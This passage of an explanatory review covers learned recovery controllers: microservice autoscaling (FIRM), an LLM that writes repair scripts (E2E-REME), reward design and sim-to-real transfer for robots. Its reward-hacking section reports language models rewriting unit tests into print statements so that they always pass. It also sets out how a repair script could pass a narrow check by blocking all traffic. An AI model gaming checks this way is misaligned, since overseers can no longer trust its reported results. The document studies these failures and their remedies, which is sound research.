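A large web service usually consists of dozens of small programs, called microservices, that send requests to one another. These programs share machines, so one can slow another by using too much of the processor, memory or network. Operators set a limit on how long a request may take, called a service-level objective. A service that exceeds the limit has in effect failed, even if every program is still running, and it recovers when its response time drops below the limit again.

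Qiu, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *FIRM*, trained a controller for this kind of failure. They staged the accidents on a cluster of 15 real machines running test applications, including a train-booking service with 41 microservices. A program called an injector caused seven types of trouble:

| Anomaly | How the injector causes it |
|---|---|
| Workload variation | Changes the rate and pattern of incoming requests |
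| Network delay | Holds back each packet for a random time |
| Processor use | Keeps chosen processor cores busy with calculations |
| Cache bandwidth and capacity | Fills the processor's shared fast memory with other data |
| Memory bandwidth | Accesses main memory continuously |
| Disk bandwidth | Reads and writes large files |
| Network bandwidth | Limits the rate of traffic in and out |

FIRM traces requests through the microservices to find the chain of calls that determines the total response time. A classifier then picks out the microservices in that chain that are probably short of resources. For each of these, the reinforcement learning agent sets limits on processor time, memory bandwidth, cache, disk bandwidth and network bandwidth. If a machine has no spare resources, FIRM starts another copy of the microservice on another machine.

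The agent's reward at each one-second step is

r = α × S × n + (1 − α) × Σ (Uᵢ / Lᵢ)

S is the permitted response time divided by the current one, n is the number of resources, and α sets the balance between the two parts. Uᵢ is how much of resource i the microservice uses, and Lᵢ is its limit. The second part discourages the agent from reserving resources that the microservice doesn't use.

This formula favours a fast recovery even though it doesn't measure time. If a service should respond within 100 milliseconds but currently needs 400, S is 0.25. With five resources and an illustrative α of 0.5, the first part of the reward is 0.625, and it rises to 2.5 once the response time is back to 100 milliseconds. Each second of delay therefore reduces the agent's reward by nearly 1.9 points, much as a robot loses reward for every step it is not standing. The discount factor of 0.9 also favours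 a fast recovery, because it halves the value of a reward that comes 6.6 seconds later.

At first the agent could not fix anything, and the injected anomalies caused so many requests to fail that it had little data to learn from. Qiu and colleagues therefore cut the early episodes short and lengthened them as the agent improved. For about the first 900 training episodes, the agent was no faster than the autoscaler in Kubernetes, the most widely used program for managing such clusters, but it was faster after about 2,500.

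FIRM's trained agent ended violations in 1.7 seconds on average, up to 9 times faster than a rule that raises resource limits in fixed steps and cuts them by a fraction, and up to 30 times faster than Kubernetes autoscaling. In tests on other applications, FIRM also had up to 9 times fewer violations than the rule and up to 16 times fewer than Kubernetes autoscaling, while reserving 29 to 62 per cent less processor capacity.

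Learning is only one possible reason for the difference in speed. The Kubernetes autoscaler measured processor use, which hardly changes when programs compete for memory bandwidth, so it could barely detect some of the anomalies. FIRM could also adjust a limit in 2 to 42 milliseconds on average, whereas starting a new copy of a microservice from scratch took about two seconds, longer than FIRM's average recovery time. A handwritten rule with the same measurements and controls might also have been fast, but the comparison did not include one.

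The same injector supplied the accidents for both training and testing. The tests on other applications therefore show that FIRM could handle the types of shortage it was trained on in software that was new to it, but not whether it could handle failures that the injector cannot produce. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that FIRM does not detect software bugs or wrong settings, and that giving more memory to a program with a leak could make matters worse.

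### The 2026 re-evaluation of learned orchestration

Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (June 2026) showed in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* how much an evaluation of a learned system can depend on the baseline it is compared with. They re-evaluated three well-known learned systems that assign computing resources: DeepRM, Decima and an autoscaler by Rossi and colleagues. Before testing, they registered nine predictions that late measurements, unusual workloads and deliberately altered inputs would harm the learned systems more than the baselines.

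Seven of the nine predictions failed, which at first looks like good news for the learned systems. The most striking case was the Rossi autoscaler, which decides how many copies of a service to run. When its measurements arrived 10 seconds late, it beat the simple threshold rule supplied with its simulator by 965 cost units. Khilji and colleagues then replaced that rule with a controller built to the Kubernetes specification and kept everything else the same. The advantage fell to 23 units:

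| Test condition | Advantage over the simple rule | Advantage over the Kubernetes-like controller |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −85.8 | −31.6 |
| Measurements 10 seconds late | +965.1 | +23.0 |
| More very long requests | −106.0 | −52.4 |
| Deliberately altered inputs | −91.0 | −36.8 |

A negative number means that the learned autoscaler cost more than the alternative. This happened in three of the four conditions for each of the two alternatives.

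The large number came from the simple rule's failure with late measurements. It kept adding copies after there were already enough, then removed too many, and swung between the minimum and the maximum. The Kubernetes-like controller stayed steady because it ignores small deviations and waits 300 seconds before it reduces the number of copies. Khilji and colleagues tried eight settings of this controller. With late measurements, the learned autoscaler's advantage never exceeded 62 units, and it lost to several of the settings.

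The cost function gave a weight of 0.90 to missed service targets, 0.09 to resources and only 0.01 to changes in the number or size of copies, so it barely reflected how often each autoscaler made such changes. In normal conditions, the learned autoscaler made about 1,500 changes in each test period, while the simple rule made 56.

When measurements arrived late, DeepRM's rival did nothing in more than two-thirds of the steps because of how it handled outdated decisions. After the experimenters changed that method, DeepRM's lead shrank by 63 per cent. Decima's published gain of 21 per cent came from a comparison on a live cluster that its released software cannot reproduce. Against the strongest rival supplied with the software, the gain was 3 per cent. But Decima beat a stronger scheduler, added by Khilji and colleagues, in all four conditions.

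These results are a reason to treat FIRM's factors of 9 and 30 with caution. Qiu and colleagues set up both rival methods themselves on a single cluster. Khilji and colleagues name FIRM as an example of this practice. The Kubernetes-like controller in the re-evaluation makes a decision only every 15 seconds. If the autoscaler in the FIRM tests ran on a similar schedule, it could not have matched FIRM's average of 1.7 seconds, however good its decisions were. An operator who cares about recovery within seconds would want to compare FIRM with a rule designed to act that quickly.

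But the re-evaluation did not test FIRM, so it does not show that FIRM's advantage would shrink by a similar amount. FIRM's tests already included Kubernetes autoscaling, which was missing from the original Rossi comparison. The 965 and 23 units are also overall running costs, not recovery times. Late measurements are a lasting problem rather than an accident to recover from. The 1.7 seconds was measured directly and does not depend on the choice of baseline.

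### E2E-REME: a language model that writes repairs

In *E2E-REME* (April 2026), Zhang, Zhai and colleagues trained a language model to write repair scripts for a wider range of failures, including crashed programs and wrong settings, which more processor time cannot fix. The scripts are playbooks for Ansible, a standard administration tool. Each playbook lists steps for the tool to carry out, such as restarting a service or correcting its configuration.

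The researchers also built MicroRemed, a test system that starts a real set of microservices, causes a failure, runs the model's script and checks whether it worked. It can produce seven types of failure: shortages of processor time, memory or disk bandwidth, lost or delayed network traffic, a crashed group of containers, and a configuration error. The model receives a report that already names the faulty service and the type of failure. It can then query the running system, write a script and revise it if it fails.

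Training starts from Qwen3-8B, a fairly small general-purpose model, and has three stages. The model first learns to imitate a teacher model's successful repairs. It is then trained by reinforcement learning on injected failures. The final stage uses cases in which the model's repair failed and a human engineer supplied a better script, and trains the model to make the engineer's script more likely and its own less likely.

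The reward in the second stage is

R = success + 0.1 × structure + 0.1 × execution + 0.5 × efficiency − 2 × unsafe

Success is 1 if the repair worked and 0 otherwise. Structure and execution measure whether the script is valid and runs without errors, and unsafe is 1 if the script contains a forbidden action. If each part can reach at most 1, a perfect repair earns 1.7 points and one with an unsafe action earns at most −0.3, so a harmless script that fails to fix the problem scores higher than an unsafe one that fixes it.

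This reward does not directly penalize time either. The efficiency term rewards short reasoning when the repair succeeds, and a language model that writes less usually finishes sooner. The algorithm compares each attempt with the average of several attempts at the same failure, so the model can learn from small differences in efficiency even after it has learned to repair that failure every time.

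The team tested the model after each stage on Online-Boutique, a demonstration web shop, with 23 easy, 49 medium and 80 hard cases:

| Training so far | Repaired: easy, medium, hard (per cent) | Average repair time: easy, medium, hard (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30, 21, 16 | 359, 319, 343 |
| Imitation of the teacher | 35, 24, 23 | 264, 250, 285 |
| Practice on injected failures | 87, 86, 70 | 36, 50, 52 |
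| Engineers' corrections | 96, 90, 79 | 39, 38, 41 |

Practice on injected failures brought by far the largest gains, tripling the success rate on hard cases and cutting the average repair time by more than four-fifths. This is stronger evidence for training on staged accidents than a comparison with a rival system, because the same model was given the same tests before and after the practice. However, the practice and the tests used the same seven types of failure, so the gains apply to types of accident the model had practiced on.

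The repair times include the model's reasoning, its queries, the script and the final check, but they cover only successful repairs and exclude the time needed to notice and diagnose the failure. The final check is narrow. After an injected processor overload, for example, MicroRemed checks only processor use in the affected service, so a repair could pass the check and still cause harm elsewhere.

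Zhang, Zhai and colleagues also tested nine larger general-purpose models with the same tools. None repaired more than half of the cases at any level of difficulty. The fastest, Qwen3-Next, took 20 to 30 seconds on a train-booking application, compared with about 40 for E2E-REME. But it repaired at most 13 per cent of the failures there, while E2E-REME repaired 71 to 83 per cent. None of the nine had trained on MicroRemed. They also date from 2025 or earlier, so the comparison does not show how a newer general model would do.

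In a trial on three production services, engineers recorded repair times with and without E2E-REME. It shortened repairs by 76 to 81 per cent, compared with 57 to 74 per cent for the better of two existing automation systems. The paper gives these results only as percentages, without the number of incidents or the times in minutes. Because the model could still write a script that breaks a cluster, the paper recommends an independent safety check before any script runs.

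## How recovery rewards are exploited

Training finds whatever behaviour earns the most reward, which is not always a quick and lasting recovery. Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose, and researchers have observed it in recovery training at least twice. A four-legged robot that Ma and colleagues trained waited half-risen until its reward was about to start. A dancing humanoid that Yang and colleagues trained skipped difficult movements and still passed its recovery test. Falling on purpose and ending the episode early have so far only been predicted for recovery training, based on arithmetic and on cases from other tasks.

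### Falling on purpose to collect the bonus

In an invented example, a robot earns 1 point each time it gets up, loses 0.01 for every step on the floor and earns 0.005 for every step on its feet. It can throw itself down, get up after 50 steps, stand for 10 steps and start again. Each 60-step cycle earns

1 − 50 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.005 = 0.55

Standing for the same 60 steps earns only 0.30, so the robot does better by falling on purpose.

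More generally, a deliberate fall gains the bonus B and turns d steps of standing into d steps on the floor. If each step on the floor costs c and each step of standing earns s, falling is profitable when

B > d × (c + s)

The limit on the bonus is 0.75 here, so a bonus of 0.7 would be safe. But if the robot learns to get up in 20 steps, the limit drops to 0.30, so a bonus that is safe early in training can become exploitable as the robot gets better at recovering. Discounting weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it, since with a discount factor of 0.99 the cycle is worth about 0.24 and standing about 0.23.

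The exploit works only if the robot earns reward for getting up and the episode continues afterwards. Many designers, including Ma and colleagues, reward being upright instead. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids*, for example, rewards the robot for staying upright and damping its remaining movement. With these rewards, the robot gains nothing by falling deliberately.

Some systems do give large bonuses for standing. *AGILE* (2026) trains two humanoids to stand up, with a standing bonus so much larger than the posture rewards that the program has to rescale the rewards during training. *Stand, Walk, Navigate* (2025) gives a four-legged robot with wheels a large bonus when its ground clearance and foot contacts meet the definition of standing. A robot that collects such a bonus at every time step it is upright gains nothing by falling. If it collects the bonus only when it becomes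 upright, the designer should compare the bonus with the limit above. Neither system is evidence that robots fall on purpose.

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the best-known related case, in which a controller was trained to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first, the controller was rewarded for riding towards the goal but not penalised for riding away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near the starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

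Rewards for partial progress in recovery can have the same flaw. If a fallen robot earns 1 point for every metre its head rises and loses nothing when its head sinks, it can bob up and down by 20 centimetres and earn 0.2 points each time without standing up.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the robot moves from s to the next state s′, it receives the extra reward

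F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Adding F never changes which policy is best.

Suppose the potential is 1 when the robot is upright and 0 when it is down, and there is no discounting. The robot then earns 1 for getting up and loses 1 for falling. If these rewards replace the plain bonus in the example, the cycle earns 0.55 − 1 = −0.45, while standing still earns 0.30. If the bobbing robot's potential is the height of its head, it also gains nothing, because it loses on the way down what it earned on the way up.

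The formula works because the potentials in the middle of a path cancel. Over N steps the extra rewards add up to γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state), whatever route the robot takes. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the proof. The extra reward lowers the long-run value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so it doesn't change which action is best.

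Klassen illustrates the difference with a row of states leading to a goal. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. If every forward move earns an extra 3 points, a step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so repeating them forever earns more than reaching the goal. If the extra points come from potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row, a backward move also loses an extra 3, so stepping forward and back loses 2 points, as it did without the extra points.

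With a discount factor of 0.99, the formula subtracts 0.01 per step from an upright robot's reward (0.99 × 1 − 1 = −0.01), which is more than the 0.005 the robot receives for standing. Standing is still the best policy because a fall subtracts a whole point at once. A designer who removed the small penalty because it looked like a mistake would lose the guarantee.

The guarantee also covers only the shaping reward, so if the designer keeps the plain bonus and adds shaping on top, falling on purpose remains the best policy. The potential must have the same value, usually zero, however the episode ends. Otherwise the robot could gain by choosing one ending over another. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other form of added reward can change the best policy in some task.

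A good potential estimates how much reward the robot can still earn from each state. For a fallen robot, this could be −0.01 times the expected number of steps until it stands. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several learning algorithms, shaping with a potential has the same effect as starting the learner with these estimates. The practical benefit may be modest. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested the method on a simulated running humanoid and found that it learned little faster than ordinary shaping, though its results depended less on the size of the rewards. It also notes that most successful robot controllers have used ordinary shaping, which has no such guarantee.

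### Ending the episode to escape the penalty

A robot that loses reward on every step may do best by ending the episode, as in the earlier example of tipping over. In another invented example, recovery earns 1, each step on the floor costs 0.01 and the episode lasts at most 500 steps. The robot has a 0.3 chance of getting up, which takes 200 steps, and otherwise stays down until the end. Trying is worth

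0.3 × (1 − 2) + 0.7 × (−5) = −3.8

If the episode also ends whenever the robot leaves a marked area, a robot that rolls out immediately scores 0. Getting better at recovery would not remove this incentive, because even a robot that always got up after 200 steps would score −1.

A penalty for ending the episode early has to exceed 3.8 to make trying to recover worthwhile. With a discount factor of 0.99, about 0.92 is enough, because discounting makes a long wait count for less. The designer could instead raise the recovery bonus above 13.7, but a bonus that large would make deliberate falls highly rewarding if the episode continued after recovery.

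The penalty can also be too large. Suppose an attempt to recover has a 10 per cent chance of taking the robot out of the area at the start. With a penalty of 20, the expected return from trying is 0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × (−3.8) = −5.42, while lying still for the whole episode gives −5. The robot would then learn not to move. In this example the penalty has to lie between 3.8 and 15.8.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes agents that ended episodes early in small grid worlds. The agents learned from demonstrations, and a network rewarded them by scoring how closely their behaviour matched. In a task where an episode could end in several ways, agents that received only negative rewards had shorter episodes but a lower success rate than agents whose rewards could be positive or negative. Negative rewards worked well in two other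 tasks, where only success could end the episode early. Agents that received only positive rewards learned none of the tasks and always ran until the time limit.

*DERAIL* (2020), a collection of diagnostic tests, uses this problem to test learning algorithms on a pair of three-state tasks. Each step gives a reward of −1 in the first task, so the agent should finish as soon as possible, and +1 in the second, so it should carry on. An algorithm biased towards ending early does well on the first task and badly on the second.

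Many recovery systems give the robot little opportunity to end an episode early. Lee and colleagues trained ANYmal's standing policy in episodes that ended only at the time limit, and *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* keeps other endings to a minimum. *Fingers as Legs* (2026), which trains a robot hand to crawl on its fingers and right itself after a fall, uses 20-second episodes that never end early. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) also replaced endings after falls with a penalty, but did so because the endings gave the learner hints about the task. These choices may explain why the clearest evidence of early exits comes from grid worlds.

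The opposite mistake is to give a robot positive reward while it is in a failed state. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Curriculum Dynamics Randomization for Fault-Tolerant Robot Control* (2021) points out that a common walking reward includes 1 point per time step even if the robot has fallen or is standing still. The paper removes this point while the robot is falling and reports more active walking in preliminary tests. A robot that stands still without falling gets the point anyway, so the change removes only part of the incentive to do nothing.

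### Passing the success check without recovering

Yang and colleagues found an example in one version of their dancing humanoid, which was allowed to stay outside the limits on height and orientation for a fixed 200 steps. This version recovered after nearly every disturbance, but in some runs the robot stood still while the recording moved past a difficult passage, or skipped the passage and rejoined later. It could still pass the recovery test, which required only that it be following the recording again within 1,000 steps.

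In their preferred version, which uses the random ending described earlier, a robot that strays for 50 steps has a 22 per cent risk of losing all future reward, compared with none under the fixed allowance. However, a robot that stands upright through a passage that the dancer also performs upright may never leave the limits, so neither rule would end its episode. Yang and colleagues found the problem by watching individual runs and did not count the skipped passages, so it is unclear how common it was or how much the random ending reduced it.

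They also trained a version with no early endings. It had the smallest error in joint angles, so a designer who looked only at that measure would have judged it the best. But it had the largest error in body position, 56 millimetres compared with 49 for the preferred version. They suspect it replaced difficult movements with simpler, more stable ones.

Averages can hide an even larger failure. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, trained a simulated humanoid to stand on one leg and lift the other. The program made the task harder whenever the average error over ten joints and the whole movement was below 0.25 radians, or about 14 degrees. The robot passed this check while keeping both feet on the ground, even though the hip that should have lifted the leg was 59 degrees (1.03 radians) from its target. This error affected one joint in ten and lasted for about 30 per cent of the movement,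 so it added only 1.03 × 0.3 / 10 = 0.03 radians to the average.

The robot passed all seven checks. Requiring it to stay upright did not help, because a robot with both feet down rarely falls. Bora recommends checking the largest error of any moving joint and confirming that the raised foot carries almost no weight and reaches a minimum height. The designer should also record how often the robot fails the check, since a check it always passes gives no information about its skill. A recovery check based on average posture could similarly pass a robot with one leg folded under it.

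During training, Bora's robot also appeared to raise its foot to between 61 and 69 per cent of the target height. The random variation that training adds to the actions was tipping the foot onto its toe. Without that variation, the robot did not lift its foot at all, so the final check has to run the policy without it, as the real robot would.

A reward can also be too high for a robot that has only nearly reached the normal state. Bora's reward for matching a commanded speed was exp(−error²/0.25), with the error in metres per second, which is almost flat near its peak. A robot told to stand still therefore earned 85 per cent of the maximum reward while drifting at 0.2 metres per second. The robot crept forward whenever it should have stood still, until Bora added a penalty proportional to its speed, which cut the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second. The main reward for Sigmaban,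 the small humanoid described earlier, has the same shape, so a similar policy could leave the robot almost but not quite upright.

Some designers use a neural network to judge success from images. In *CriticHack* (2026), a robot had to stack a named object, but the network gave high scores to stacks made with the wrong one. Training on those scores made wrong stacks more common. The fix was to copy the scene, return every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and have the network score an image of the altered copy. With this reward, task success rose from 19 to 82 per cent and the wrong stacks disappeared. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved, failed on a drawer-opening task because successful attempts often nudged the neighbouring drawers.

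A check that covers only the injected symptom can be exploited in a similar way. Unless the safety rules forbid it, a repair script could pass MicroRemed's narrow check for processor overload by blocking all incoming requests, because an idle service uses little processor time. This is an inference from the check's design, not an observed case. Sending test requests and measuring the response time would catch the exploit.

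For robots, a check that combines several conditions is harder to game. *Stand, Walk, Navigate* requires the right ground clearance, exactly four feet in contact and a body within about 18 degrees of level. *Fingers as Legs* requires the hand to stay within 10 degrees of its normal tilt and turn slowly for half a second, which excludes a hand that swings through the upright position. The hand met this condition in 28 of 32 simulated falls. Fu and colleagues also require the robot to follow speed commands again, so it cannot pass by freezing in an upright pose.

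### Accident generators that exploit their own reward

An algorithm that searches for accidents has its own reward. In *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning*, Cho and Behl (2020) trained an agent to make Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, crash in a simulator. The agent controlled another car, the time of day, rain, fog and road wetness. It earned 100 points for a collision and, on every other step, 1 divided by the time to collision, which they calculated as the distance between the cars divided by the difference in their speeds.

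The agent set the fog to 100 per cent. Apollo could no longer read the traffic light and stopped without a crash. Cho and Behl consider stopping a logical response but note that a sudden stop could cause a collision with other traffic.

The reward formula may have encouraged this result, although Cho and Behl do not suggest this. The formula ignores the cars' directions, so two cars driving towards each other, each at 10 metres per second, have a speed difference of zero. The agent then earns nothing, even though the cars are about to collide. If Apollo stops, the difference rises to 10, and the agent earns 1 point per step when the cars are 10 metres apart. A hundred such steps earn it as much as a collision. Replacing the speed difference with the speed at which the gap between the cars is closing would remove this flaw.

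In a second experiment, the agent could control only the other car's speed, forward or in reverse, along a fixed route. The other car moved out of Apollo's way, waited until Apollo was behind it and then reversed into it. Restricting the agent's controls produced the intended kind of accident, though Cho and Behl describe only one example.

If the fog never lifted, it would be a poor accident for recovery training, because no driving action could restore the car's view. The car described earlier, which learned to block the road by driving in circles, also earned its reward without producing useful practice. A designer can limit a generator to physically plausible changes and reward it only for accidents from which the controller sometimes recovers. But the generator and the controller need separate rewards, because otherwise both could gain from accidents that are easy to stage and easy to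 fix.

### When honest recovery rarely succeeds

Exploits become more attractive when the intended behaviour seldom earns a reward. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied this with two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, learning to solve programming problems. A model earned 0.5 points if its program compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. Wu and Tang deliberately let the models rewrite the tests but never told them to.

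For about the first ten training steps, the models often tried to rewrite the tests, but their own programs usually failed the new ones. They then went back to attempting the problems, with little success. After about 25 steps, they started rewriting the tests again, replacing the checks with simple print commands that could not fail. The pattern appeared in all five training runs of each model. By the end, Phi-4-mini rewrote the tests in 99.9 per cent of attempts and Llama in 78.9 per cent.

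Two experiments tested whether too little reward for honest solutions caused the return to cheating. In the first, the models were given easier problems. Phi-4-mini kept solving them and did not return to cheating, but Llama solved fewer and did return to it. In the second, Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, with limits ranging from 50 down to 10 out of 256 attempts. The lower the limit, the sooner both models went back to rewriting the tests.

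Recovery training could have the same problem with accidents that are too hard. In the example of the robot that can leave the marked area, trying to recover is worth −3.8 if the chance of recovery is 0.3 and −4.8 if it is 0.05. A penalty of 4 for ending the episode would therefore prevent quitting only after the easier accident. This is another reason to begin with easier accidents. The designer should also make the penalty large enough to prevent quitting after the hardest accident in training.

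The comparison is limited because Wu and Tang's models already knew enough about programming to attack the tests from the first step, whereas an untrained robot policy has to discover an exploit by chance. Wu and Tang also deliberately gave the models an unusually easy exploit. Their results apply more directly to language models that write repair scripts, if those models can change the program that checks their work. The robots trained by Ma's and Yang's teams exploited their rewards even though they could usually recover, so scarce reward is not the only cause of reward hacking.

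Wu and Tang also tested a remedy that reduces the reward when the model's internal activity resembles a pattern associated with taking shortcuts. It cut test rewriting to 24.9 per cent for Phi-4-mini and 15.1 per cent for Llama. Phi-4-mini then solved 12 per cent of new problems honestly, compared with 1.2 per cent without the remedy and 15.2 per cent when it had trained without access to the tests. Removing access therefore worked better, and Wu and Tang say it is generally simpler. The equivalent in recovery training is to deny the controller access to the success check and the rules for ending an episode.

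## When the real accident differs from the rehearsed one

A controller can earn its reward in the simulator without exploiting loopholes and still fail after a real accident, because the real accident differs from those it trained on. Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance caused by such a difference.

### Where brittleness comes from

The most obvious mismatch is a type of accident that training left out. For example, HoST and HumanUP, two of the get-up controllers described earlier, were not trained on falls under a table. If training is narrow enough, a controller can fail to get up even from a new fallen pose, as the one that copied a single recorded movement often did.

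The simulated physics can also be wrong. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) lists many of the errors. Real materials deform under pressure and friction changes with sliding speed, but simulators usually reduce contact to a few points with a simple friction rule. Most also assume that a motor produces the commanded torque at once, whereas real motors lag and their gears have some play. A battery's voltage drops under heavy load, which lowers the available torque when a robot is pushing hardest to stand up. Recovery probably suffers more from these errors than walking does, because a fallen robot touches the floor with its knees, elbows and back and often needs nearly full torque.

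Training can teach a controller to rely on such an error, since movements that work only because of it still earn a reward. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains humanoids to walk like people, describes a mild case. In simulation the robot walked well with stiff ankles. On real ground it often stumbled when a foot landed at an unusual angle, so the designers added rough terrain to the simulation.

Some accidents also spoil the measurements that recovery depends on. ANYmal, for example, could not rely on its usual speed estimate after a fall. Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, describe the same problem in a robot that drags its body because two legs have failed. They instead estimated speed with a network trained on simulated robots with the same failures.

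*Blind Dexterity* (2026) removed the inertial sensor, which measures tilt and rotation, from the inputs to a walking humanoid's controller. The robot still recovered from pushes, though less robustly than with the sensor. A controller that also lacked its own previous commands could not recover, probably because the difference between a joint's commanded and measured angles reveals the load on that joint. Each controller trained without the missing inputs from the start, so the test does not show what happens when a sensor fails during a fall.

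Simulated faults often follow a fixed pattern, and a policy can come to depend on it. Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026), in *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, trained a comparison policy on faults that always lasted the whole episode. When they let the robot run normally first and then introduced a fault from outside the training range, the policy's performance collapsed and stayed low. Because the fault was both late and unfamiliar, the test does not show how much each factor contributed. Starting and ending faults at random times, and including some episodes without faults, would remove the fixed timing from training.

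### Domain randomisation

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between simulated and real behaviour that makes a trained policy do worse on the real system. The simulator doesn't have to be exact for a policy to transfer, as long as the policy can tolerate the errors. Domain randomisation is the most common way to train this tolerance. At the start of each episode, the program draws the simulator's settings p at random, and training maximises the average return over all of them:

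average over p of J(π, p)

J(π, p) is the return of policy π in a simulator with settings p. Sigmaban's training, for example, randomised friction, trunk mass and battery voltage. Designers also randomise sensor noise, delays and motor strength. Randomisation works best when the real machine's values lie within the chosen ranges.

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, show mathematically what randomisation leaves out. Changing a robot's simulated mass or friction has the same effect on its joints as adding an extra torque:

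ordinary simulated dynamics = commanded torque + τ(s, p)

The extra torque τ depends on the robot's state s and the random settings p, but the simulator fixes the formula. If no choice of p reproduces the real difference, widening the range of p will not help. For example, many simulators do not let the designer change how soft contacts are during training, and simple motor models leave out friction that varies with speed and the uneven pull of a motor's magnets.

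Cha and colleagues replaced the fixed formula with a small neural network that turns the robot's state into extra torques. This network gets new random weights in every episode, so the policy has to cope with many different errors. They report that a 1.8-metre humanoid walked more robustly with this training than with ordinary randomisation, both in simulation and in reality.

Neither method creates a new type of accident. Changing mass, friction or torque can't turn a flat board into a ladder that can trap an arm. The designer also has to know what to randomise. The *HuMBLE* team added rough ground only after seeing the stiff-ankled walk fail in the real world.

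### Getting up from under furniture

*ROOF* (October 2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to recover when it is lying under a table, an accident that open-floor training omits. The robot can't stand up right away because its torso would hit the tabletop, so it first has to crawl out or push the table away.

The policy's only inputs are the robot's rotation, tilt, joint positions, joint speeds and last command, so it has no direct information about the obstacle. Training begins on an open floor. In the last stage, half of the episodes still use the open floor, a quarter put the robot under a plate that can only move up and down, and a quarter put it under a loose plate.

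The reward for making room uses the 29 simple shapes that represent the robot's body in the simulator. For each shape under the plate, the program calculates dᵢ, the shortest sideways move that would bring it clear, and adds these up:

D = d₁ + d₂ + … + d₂₉

The robot earns this reward only when D falls below its lowest value so far in the episode or, once the robot is fully clear of the plate, when the gap between them reaches a new maximum. Unlike the bobbing robot in the earlier example, it therefore gains nothing by repeatedly sliding in and out. The reward does not specify a direction, and it applies only while the robot is low and supporting itself with its hands.

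The designers compared the policy with HoST, HumanUP and an open-source controller that combines walking and recovery. A trial counted as a success if the robot stood up within 20 seconds and stayed up for 3 more. The figures are success rates in per cent, from 1,024 trials on the open floor and 512 under each kind of plate:

| Controller | Open floor | Plate that only lifts | Loose plate |
|---|---|---|---|
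| *ROOF* | 100 | 88.5 | 98.6 |
| HoST | 98.7 | 59.8 | 80.9 |
| HumanUP | 97.6 | 34.4 | 74.4 |
| Combined walking and recovery | 68.1 | 2.1 | 4.9 |

HoST and HumanUP were almost perfect on the open floor, so a test there would not have revealed their failures under the plates. The comparison gives the new policy an advantage, because it was trained under plates and the designers picked it from several training runs partly for its success there.

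The policy needed both practice under plates and a reward for making room, which guided it towards a solution. When the designers removed that reward but kept the plates, success under the lifting plate fell to 18.9 per cent, well below the rate for HoST, which had never trained with such a plate.

They then tested the full policy on a real G1:

| Scene | Recoveries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
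| Open floor, for comparison | 20 of 20 | 100 per cent |
| Single movable board | 10 of 13 | 76.9 per cent |
| Table | 27 of 35 | 77.1 per cent |
| Equipment case | 12 of 16 | 75.0 per cent |
| Long wooden box | 12 of 14 | 85.7 per cent |
| Board and ladder | 7 of 29 | 24.1 per cent |
| Block with loose planks | 8 of 10 | 80.0 per cent |
| Timber pieces | 19 of 33 | 57.6 per cent |
| All seven obstacle scenes | 95 of 150 | 63.3 per cent |

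The movable board closely resembles the loose plate in the simulator, where the policy succeeded in 98.6 per cent of trials. Most of the drop to 76.9 per cent with the real board therefore probably comes from differences between simulated and real physics, though 13 attempts give only a rough estimate. The table differed more from the simulated plate because the robot could not move it at all, yet the success rate was about the same.

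The ladder caused a different problem. As the robot pushed up against the board, its arm could slip between the rungs, and a rung then hooked its forearm as it rose. Gaps between the timber pieces trapped limbs similarly. Training had used single flat plates, so the robot had not encountered this problem before, and it had no cameras or touch sensors to detect it. In the four scenes with one obstacle, the robot recovered in 61 of 78 attempts (78 per cent), compared with 34 of 72 (47 per cent) in the scenes with several. The designers ran no other controller in the real scenes and give no average recovery times.

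### One policy for seven bodies

Practice can also carry over to situations that are quite new. In *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies*, Jonathan Spraggett trained one get-up policy on several simulated humanoids, 48 to 81 centimetres tall and weighing 2.8 to 7.9 kilograms. The policy controls the same five types of joint on every robot. It receives no description of the robot's body, so it has to respond to how the body moves.

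Spraggett left out each of the seven robots in turn, trained on the other six and tested the policy on the missing one. It succeeded in 72 per cent of attempts on a robot called Wolfgang, but in only 17 to 42 per cent on the others.

The choice of training robots mattered more than their number. Success on Wolfgang rose from 37 per cent with one training robot to 86 per cent with four whose sizes and proportions covered the range without large gaps, then dipped slightly with six. Training on three extreme robots with nothing in between gave at most 16 per cent. Similarly, a few extreme accidents may prepare a policy less well than a series that runs from mild to severe.

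The 86 per cent is the best result for the robot that skills transferred to most easily, so it is closer to an upper limit than to a typical value. On Sigmaban, the other robot in this test, success peaked at about 46 per cent. All the tests were run in simulation.

### Adapting on the spot

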